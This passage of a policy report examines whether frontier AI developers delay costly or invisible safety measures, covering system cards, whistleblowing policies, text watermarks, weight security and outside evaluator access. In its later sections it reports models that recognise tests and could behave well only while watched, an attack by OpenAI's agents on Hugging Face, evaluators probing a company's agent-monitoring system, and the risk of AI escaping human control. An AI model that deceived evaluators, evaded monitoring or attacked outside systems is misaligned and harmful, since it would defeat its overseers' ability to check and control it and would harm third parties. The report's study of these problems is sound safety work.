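The evidence for 2026 is less complete. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and published a joint system card for it and Claude Mythos 5. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April with a new name and a new safety framework to follow. Its safety report was available by 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, so the report came at most 56 days after the launch and may have come the same day. When Google upgraded a Gemini reasoning mode in February, a spokesperson pointed to the earlier model's evaluations. This resembles the GPT-4.1 case, because Google in effect decided that the new version did not need its own report.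 These cases cannot show whether late cards have become rarer.

System cards can also be published on time but contain little detail. In 2025 AI Lab Watch found that Google DeepMind's report on a more powerful version of Gemini 2.5 included almost nothing about its safeguards against biological misuse. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI on whether its models could speed up AI research, one of the main dangers that other developers test for.

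### Whistleblowing policies

A company that already has a whistleblowing policy can publish it for almost nothing. Large companies in other industries, such as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, go much further by publishing yearly figures on the reports they receive.

OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. It released its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, after journalists revealed that it had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. A year later, it was still the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to have published a full policy. Anthropic has since published one too. According to the Institute, OpenAI's current version dates from January 2026 and Anthropic's from February 2026. Both cover what staff can report, how the company investigates and how it protects them from retaliation. Anthropic's policy deals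 in particular with breaches of its safety framework.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by June 2026. Google's general code of conduct names channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta's code mentions a whistleblower policy but does not link to it, and outsiders cannot access it. Meta told the Institute that it was writing further rules for AI risks, which would let employees report dangers anonymously and send the reports to its chief AI officer. xAI has said that employees can report imminent threats to public safety to the government.

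Keeping these policies private is the clearest failure to adopt a cheap, visible measure, because publishing them poses no obvious engineering obstacle or security risk. Publication may still have a downside for companies. As the Institute points out, a private policy can hide restrictive terms. A company that published such terms would face criticism, and one that published generous terms would find it harder to go back on them when an employee embarrassed it.

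### One text watermark used and another withheld

Most developers whose models generate images or audio label that output. The promises of 2023 did not cover text, and the commitments that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published in Seoul mention only audio and visual content. OpenAI and Google each built a text watermark anyway, but made opposite decisions about whether to use it.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of likely candidates. A watermark uses a secret key to tilt these choices slightly, in a pattern that readers do not notice. Suppose the key marks half the candidates as favoured at each step. In ordinary text of 200 words, about 100 will be favoured, give or take 7. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the text will contain about 130, which would almost never happen by chance. In a text of 20 words, the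 same tilt produces about 13 favoured words instead of 10, which could easily happen by chance. Detecting a watermark therefore takes a fair amount of text, and translating the text or having another model rewrite it can remove the watermark by replacing the favoured words.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a text watermarking tool ready for about a year. It was 99.9% effective on long enough passages, according to internal documents, and did not make ChatGPT's writing worse. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% had said they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks and a rival did not. OpenAI publicly gave other reasons for not releasing the tool. It wrote that people could get around the watermark by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and that detection could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as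 a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, but Google went ahead with text watermarking anyway.

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024 with a system called SynthID. Its version draws several candidate words and runs them through a knockout tournament, in which the secret key decides each match. Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, October 2024). They tested it on nearly 20 million real Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The rates at which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most, too little to distinguish from chance. They too acknowledged that heavy rewriting and translation weaken the watermark.

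| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on cost | Nearly 30% of surveyed users would use ChatGPT less if a rival had no watermark | No measurable change in ratings across nearly 20 million responses |
| Stated concerns | Easy to evade; may stigmatise non-native English writers | Weaker after rewriting or translation |
| Decision | Withheld | In use since 2024 |

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI overestimated the cost of watermarking and Google measured it properly. Google's users rated individual answers without knowing which ones had a watermark, so their ratings show only that the writing was no worse. OpenAI asked people how they would react if they knew. A student who hands in ChatGPT's work as their own cares much more about getting caught than about slightly worse prose. People often exaggerate what they will do when asked a hypothetical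 question, but even if only a fifth of those who said they would use ChatGPT less meant it, OpenAI would have lost some business from about 6% of users.

Google also had less to lose from watermarking. ChatGPT had far more users in 2024, and Google at first gave the public no simple way to check whether a text came from Gemini, so few people risked being exposed by the watermark. The lack of a simple public check reduced the risk to Google but also made the watermark less visible, since outsiders need a detector to establish that it is present. In October 2024, Google released the method as open-source code for other developers to use. In May 2025, it announced a detection service, initially for a limited group of testers that included journalists and researchers.

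OpenAI said in August 2024 that it was still considering a text watermark for ChatGPT alongside alternatives, and it had not released one by the end of 2025. Google has kept SynthID, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed strong watermark protection across all kinds of content among Google DeepMind's achievements.

The comparison supports the claim that developers delay costly measures. Both companies had the technology ready, and it worked about as well as such methods can, but OpenAI, which had more users to lose, held it back. The comparison covers only two companies, though, and concern about non-native writers may have been a significant reason for OpenAI's decision.

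### Where the lapses cluster

The Future of Life Institute checked two other low-cost documents. One is a behaviour specification, which sets out how a developer wants its models to act, for example when a user's instructions conflict with the developer's rules. The other is a questionnaire on safety practices that the G7 countries introduced in February 2025, with the answers published online.

| As of June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
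|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, six months late |
| Full whistleblowing policy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Behaviour specification | Yes | Yes | No | Promised | No |
| G7 questionnaire | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The five companies had published 12 of the 20 documents. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published all four, while Meta and xAI had published only the framework. Choosing other documents would change the total, but the differences between companies are too large for that choice to explain. The framework is the only one of the four documents that all five companies had promised to governments by a fixed date. Without it, the count falls to 7 out of 15.

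Competition probably contributed to the late system cards, as all four lapses came during a crowded half-year of releases, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and dated its system card the same day, while OpenAI's card for deep research was still missing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card but published one with its reasoning model o3 two days later, so it could produce a card on time for a model it considered important enough.

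Worrying findings do not reliably delay a system card either. Anthropic reported in May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4, that it could not rule out dangerous biological abilities in the model. The late cards for deep research and Grok 4 did both contain worrying findings about weapons, which might suggest that companies hesitate to publish such results.

Developers often adopt cheap, visible measures, but not reliably. Anthropic is the most reliable and xAI the least; none of the known late system cards from 2025 was Anthropic's. Even companies that publish a framework on time tend to leave out the parts that could later stop a release, such as a measurable limit or a named person with the power to block it.

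## Protecting model weights from theft

Weight security is the standard example of a costly, invisible safety measure, because good protection is expensive and hardly anyone outside a company can see how well it protects its model weights. Companies averaged 17% on weight security in the White House study, which mainly reflects how little they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

Whoever steals the weights gets most of what the developer paid for. RAND (2024), an American research institute, put the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security until 2022, said his research group had stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama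 2 for a few hundred dollars.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
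| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, a restricted interface to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, security built into chips, four independent layers |
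| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the controls of lower levels. SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the weights. Leading agencies carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but reserve their full effort for a few targets.

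RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that declines to build SL5 can therefore cite respectable experts whether it argues that SL5 is unnecessary or that it wouldn't work.

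### Why SL5 would take years and slow research

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, several years to work, and the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, produced the draft with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others.

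Under the draft standard, a developer would do its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in more isolated enclaves within that network, and these enclaves would run only code that the company had tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would slow down a thief who got past the other defenses. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, and at one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice the theft.

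The same protections get in the way of ordinary work. Researchers who wanted to run new code on the weights would have to wait for it to pass testing. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity most. Some insisted that a company should cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unrealistic.

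Some parts of SL5 take years to prepare. Buildings need shielding to keep equipment from leaking signals, and chips need security features that manufacturers must design in from the start. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated, and commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Ladish thought it might take five years and about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admitted the cost was a guess. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

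Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay, because much of the work is construction, procurement and hiring, which a company with enough money can start at any time.

### What developers promise

Developers' frameworks cover security in much less detail than dangerous capabilities. In 2025, developers planned to reach SL3 or SL4 at most for very powerful models, except for Anthropic, which said it would eventually protect its weights against states.

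| Developer and date of framework | Promise | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintain or improve its current protections; SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry | Near SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Recommended levels that rise with a model's capabilities | SL2 to SL4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A "High" standard made up of general controls, with a stricter "Critical" standard to follow | Not stated |
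| xAI, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | About SL3 |
| Meta, 2025 (since replaced) | Prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Not stated |

These promises are hard to compare because only Google DeepMind used RAND's scale throughout. It described its security levels as recommendations and reserved SL4 for AI that could do nearly all AI research without people. OpenAI did not say which attackers its High standard should stop, so even an auditor with full access could not easily decide whether the company had met it. xAI was clearer about the kind of attacker it meant to stop, but it excluded states.

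Anthropic's position changed most. Under its 2025 policy, the next security standard, ASL-4, was supposed to stop states from stealing its weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one list of what the company plans to do by itself and another of what it thinks every developer should do. Only the second list includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which it recommends for AI that can automate research or replace scarce experts in designing chemical or biological weapons. The company writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself, because if careful developers paused to build strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

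SL4 may be too low. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by an Anthropic research lead, predicted that the first AI systems able to transform the economy would need protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. A commenter replied that this amounted to SL4, and that states would want such systems badly enough to make stealing them a top priority. No leading developer has promised in its framework to reach SL5.

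### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about its security controls. In October 2024, it listed the ones it planned for its ASL-3 Security Standard, and the list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who needed the model weights would get access only for a limited time, after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and using a physical security key. Staff computers would run only approved software. The company would plant fake model weights to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

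Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 security standard on 22 May 2025, together with new protections against misuse, when it released Claude Opus 4. It announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and early limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started this work before any of its models needed it, because it expected that one soon might. This counts against the claim that developers delay costly, invisible measures, since the work was expensive and mostly invisible, and Anthropic had much of it ready by the model's release.

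On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet by amending a footnote that listed which attackers the standard did not cover. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), insiders with permission to request access to systems that process weights could fall outside the standard, as could state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

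Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Its planned controls did include measures against insiders, such as a programme for reporting suspicious behaviour, and a company can still defend against attackers that its standard excludes. But the exclusion covers more than disloyal employees, because a hacker who takes over an employee's computer can do whatever that employee can do. This is one reason RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so the amended standard requires less than SL3 on this point.

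The timing suggests that Anthropic could not yet meet the old wording and changed it so that the release could go ahead. The company has not said so, and it may have noticed late that it had promised more than it intended. Outsiders know about the change only because Anthropic publishes a record of its amendments. They can compare the two footnotes, but not the protections that employees faced before and after the change.

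### Anthropic's security goals for 2026 and 2027

Anthropic's policy now relies on a public list of goals, which the company calls a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are not binding, but the company promises to report whether it has met them. It has also said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

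In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting ambitious security projects by 1 April, and it announced their launch on 2 April. One project was a small, extremely secure research environment, with isolated networks and matching physical protection, to test how much these measures would slow staff down. The company planned to finish the first phase, a list of the necessary parts with estimates of cost and time, by 15 May. On 5 May, it postponed this to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on more immediate weaknesses. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

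In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototypes, run real workloads in them and begun to use some of the controls regularly. It had not concentrated on the matching physical security, which was part of the original plan. The phase finished four and a half months late, and Anthropic itself judged it a success. Still, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the old wording and dates, and few companies make their delays this easy to find.

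By the end of November, Amodei had written that Anthropic trained sensitive models on isolated clusters. If "isolated" means roughly the same thing in both statements, the company did within seven months what it had doubted it could do in one to two years, and the work was less difficult than it had believed. But a cluster without an internet connection can still fall far short of SL5.

Anthropic's larger goal is to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, but employees and the board can read all of it. In the same document, Anthropic calls it plausible that its AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but if both dates hold, it could have such a system for several months before it completes the planned security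 improvements.

### Why a company cannot easily prove that it is secure

A company that describes its defences in detail helps attackers, and even a list of strong controls is weak evidence of security, because a thief needs only one way in. If a company had a 99% chance of blocking each of RAND's 38 attack methods, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 68% chance of blocking all 38. An inspector could check the defences against 37 of the methods, find nothing wrong, and still miss a weakness to the last one.

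A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence that a company's defences are strong, because the company may have failed to notice a theft. Most of the more advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them, and national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Auditors can help at the lower levels. RAND's controls for SL3 and SL4 refer to existing government standards, such as the American rules for cloud services that hold sensitive federal data, and accredited firms already check companies against these. There is no agreement on what an auditor should look for at SL5. Even in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies a secure facility, so rivals have little reason to rely on the certification.

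A company's security protects the world much less if its rivals stay vulnerable. If two companies have equally dangerous models and a state has a 20% chance of stealing each one, it has a 36% chance of getting at least one. If the first company spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 2%, the state's chance falls only to about 22%, because the other model is still as easy to steal. If both companies cut their risk to 2%, it falls to about 4%.

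Most of the benefit of a company's security depends on its rivals' security, which it cannot inspect. In its policy, Anthropic promises to follow its recommendations for the whole industry more closely when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same, but it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

Governments could learn more about a company's security than its rivals do. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legal rules that would count any theft of a major model's weights as a critical safety incident. A duty to report these incidents would make it harder for a company to hide a theft it knew about, but would reveal nothing about its defences before a theft happened.

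### Signs that security has improved

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security considerably. According to people close to the company, some rooms now opened only with a fingerprint, much of its core technology sat on offline computers, and systems could connect to the internet only with explicit approval. Employees could discuss certain projects only with colleagues who worked on them. The effort sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model and OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

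These measures were costly, because they made it harder for staff to share work, and the public learned of them only through the press. They count against the claim that developers delay costly, invisible measures. But OpenAI also had a strong business reason to act, because the measures protect the research that rivals would most like to copy. They would not have stopped distillation, for which a rival needs only the answers that any customer can get. The case fits Ladish's prediction that commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4, but not SL5. A company loses money if a competitor copies its methods, but if a foreign state uses its model to build weapons, most of the harm falls on other people.

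In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, and that it had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's framework requires additional safeguards for such models even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, describes this requirement as unusual among developers. OpenAI thus applied a costly internal rule before customers had the model, although outsiders cannot verify the controls or how much work stopped.

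Anthropic's security team also grew, from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, Ladish said, and the company has since moved other engineers to security work. It is less clear how much safer the weights have become. In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Two years later, the commentary put them at roughly SL3. Both are informed estimates without a published assessment of each company, and they differ too little to establish much progress.

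### Breaches and leaks

Publicly known incidents at leading developers have mostly involved simple mistakes.

- In 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had accidentally published a digital key that let anyone use private xAI models, including unreleased ones. A security firm had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April.
- In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed its web traffic, and taken names and email addresses of some customers who build on its models.
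- In March 2026, Anthropic exposed information about its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview through a wrongly configured website system. Later that month, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- In April 2026, according to press reports, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to a small number of partners.

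None of these incidents is known to have exposed a model's weights. The xAI key and the contractor's access let people use a model but not copy it. Other losses can still be serious. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away a valuable training method in a short conversation but can't memorise terabytes of weights.

The incidents are better evidence about cheap, invisible measures than about costly ones. xAI did not cancel a leaked key in time, which would have taken minutes, and Anthropic did not check the settings of a website system in time, which would have taken little longer. Outsiders would not have noticed either measure. This supports the claim that developers neglect invisible measures even when they are cheap, but only to a limited extent, because nobody reports the many keys that companies cancel promptly.

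In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology. Executives told staff that April, but the public didn't learn of the breach until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. More recent breaches may therefore still be secret.

### Delayed, not yet due or unknown

Companies have a reasonable defence for not operating at SL5 today. If current models would not give a hostile state a decisive advantage, SL5 would bring little benefit for its cost. It would also slow safety research along with everything else. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work inside the enclaves. Those who test ways of controlling powerful models need to run many experiments on the newest ones. AI may also soon do much of the security work itself, which would make SL5 less expensive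 to reach later.

This is a much weaker defence for not preparing. AI can find flaws in software, but a company still has to construct buildings and wait for new chips. RAND advises companies to get each security level right before they invest in the next, and Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to fix immediate weaknesses first follows that advice. But RAND advises companies that may have to move up several levels within a few years to start the slowest work at once, alongside the basic improvements. A company that expects AI to automate its research as early as 2027 is clearly one of them.

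Whether a measure is late therefore depends on what exactly a company promised and how long the work takes.

| Measure | Status at the end of 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's protection against sophisticated insiders | Delayed | Removed from the standard in May 2025; central records to help detect such insiders are due in January 2027 |
| Physical security for Anthropic's isolated prototype | Delayed | Part of the original plan, but left for later |
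| SL4 at Google DeepMind | Not yet due | Recommended only once AI can do nearly all AI research |
| Operating at SL5 | Not yet due | No leading developer has promised it |
| Slow preparation for SL5 | Under way at Anthropic, unknown elsewhere | Only Anthropic has published dated goals |
| Actual strength of defences at all five developers | Unknown | No public independent assessment |

Some measures are "not yet due" partly because the companies set their own thresholds. The table lists Anthropic as late mainly because it wrote down specific goals and dates. Meta and xAI have no entries for delay, perhaps only because they gave outsiders nothing to measure them against.

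## Time for testing and access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can see more of a developer's testing than of its security, but much of the testing is still hidden from them. Before a release, developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They often let an independent outside evaluator run tests too. Developers then publish results in the system card, but they seldom report how many days the testers had, which version of the model they tested, or what they left out for lack of time.

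Some companies do not name their outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company preferred not to disclose which organisations it used. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK governments' AI institutes, and wrote that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant".

Tests that come last delay the release, so if developers cut whatever is costly and hard to see, test periods should have shrunk.

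### Known test periods

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

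The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, a reasoning model due out that month, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI responded that automated tests had sped up the work and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

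Evaluators sometimes publish their testing dates, and developers occasionally do too. METR's public list of its evaluations gives publication dates but not the length of each test.

| Model and date | Tester | Time | Source | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About six months | Financial Times | No known dispute |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own staff | One week | Washington Post | Denied cutting corners, not the week |
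| o1, December 2024 | UK and US government institutes | "Limited", with no number of days | The institutes' joint report | No known dispute |
| o3, April 2025 | Some outside testers | Less than a week | Financial Times | Said its tests had become more efficient |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Access three weeks before release | METR's evaluation report | No known dispute |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access about four weeks before release | METR's evaluation report | No known dispute |
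| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release | Anthropic's system card | Anthropic's own account |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not in METR's list | METR | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Not in METR's list | METR | – |

These testing periods cover different work. GPT-4's testers were exploring a new kind of system while OpenAI was still changing it. OpenAI's staff spent their week with GPT-4o running prepared tests on a nearly finished model. Even for the same model, o3, some testers had less than a week while METR had three weeks. Access to an early version also lengthens the reported period, but the testers may never have seen the version released to the public.

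The fall from months in 2023 to days or weeks in 2024 and 2025 is probably too large for these differences to explain fully, especially since testers needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. There is no clear trend after that, and METR, the only tester in the table with two known periods, got slightly more time for GPT-5 than for o3. Developers also release models more often than in 2023, so an evaluator that gets three weeks with each of six models a year spends 18 weeks on one company's systems, and much of what it learns from one model applies to the next.

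A short test can leave an evaluator unable to give an assessment. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, found no gross misbehaviour in its first tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real intentions without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken too long, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published this in the system card. If the card had only named Apollo as a tester, readers might have assumed that Apollo had completed an assessment.

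### Automated tests and trials with people

Automated tests are the cheapest way to look for dangerous abilities. The developer gives the model a set of questions or tasks, software marks the answers, and the test can run overnight. But a high score on questions about viruses does not establish that the model would help a real person make one.

A human uplift trial measures this directly. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. The difference between their results is the uplift. A trial costs much more than an automated test and takes far longer, because researchers have to recruit, pay and supervise participants and often have experts mark the work.

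Several developers have run such trials though no law required it. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on steps towards creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, too little to rule out chance. Meta ran trials of Llama 3 on hacking and on chemical and biological attacks, and found no significant benefit to the volunteers. In 2025, Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people with only the internet averaged 25%, and plans by people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. RAND ran a similar planning study in 2024 and found no significant difference.

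A finding of "no significant uplift" in a small trial is weak reassurance, because small trials can easily miss a real danger. If a quarter of people succeed at a task without a model and half succeed with it, a trial with ten people in each group would detect the difference at most about one time in five. A trial with 100 people in each group would almost always detect it.

Active Site, an outside research nonprofit, ran the largest trial in a working laboratory. It followed 153 beginners for eight weeks and published the results in early 2026. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core series of tasks, though the AI group did somewhat better at most of the individual steps. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out.

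An evaluator with three or four weeks could not run an eight-week trial. A developer would have to delay the release by a month or more, or run the trial on an earlier model and assume that the result applies to the new one. There is therefore a technical reason, as well as a commercial one, to rely on automated tests. Still, the companies' own trials count somewhat against the charge that developers delay costly, invisible safety measures. The trials were costly, and at least Anthropic's produced a worrying result, which the company published.

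### From finished models to work inside the company

At first, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models with limited access. When Google DeepMind let outside groups test Gemini 1.0 Ultra before release, the model still had its safety training and filters, and the groups could not retrain it. They could test what the model refused to do, but not what someone could do with it after removing those protections.

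Government testers gained access to models slowly, as the UK's AI Safety Institute had found after the Bletchley summit. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that in August 2024 OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. A year later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* described the early access government testers had received to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web.

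By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI was arranging outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments. METR (2025) called its assessment "a big step forward" because it covered the risk that GPT-5 or a slightly more capable successor could escape human control. OpenAI gave METR confidential information for this work and in return required that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve what METR published.

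Evaluators then began to argue that tests of finished models would soon stop working. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model able to recognise a test and to deceive could behave well only during tests, and asked for access to models' inner workings. It also proposed that outsiders examine training runs, because a model's bad tendencies may grow during training and then become hidden, so an evaluator who sees only the final version could miss them. Apollo Research argued that an independent reviewer could examine the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which would give the developer credibility without revealing its methods. UK AISI, the British government's institute, has also suggested testing models at intervals throughout their lives, for instance when a developer gives them new tools.

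Earlier access need not delay training or release, because evaluators can test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training, while training continues. Long test periods cause delays mainly when they come at the end of development, and developers choose when to schedule them.

Embedded evaluators get even more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by GovAI researchers, defines an embedded assessment as one in which outsiders get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do, usually in the company's offices. It dates the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR described one weakness it found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

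OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

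The two organisations also investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the software company Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave the three investigators two days on site, then extended this to six over two further visits. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved and had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. But OpenAI agreed to the extra visits after the investigators found gaps in early drafts, and it supplied fuller records on request.

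Evaluators with inside access have published conclusions critical of developers. After seeing non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing access". They would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessment staff. Anthropic could redact sensitive material from their reports, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general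 support, which is weaker than a commitment.

The terms were harder to negotiate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* repeats its earlier finding that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about exposing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

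On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

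Anthropic does not offer these terms to everyone. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So Anthropic has kept most of its promise with one evaluator, which it chose itself.

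### The dismissed researchers

In early October, after Altman's promise but before OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, the company fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

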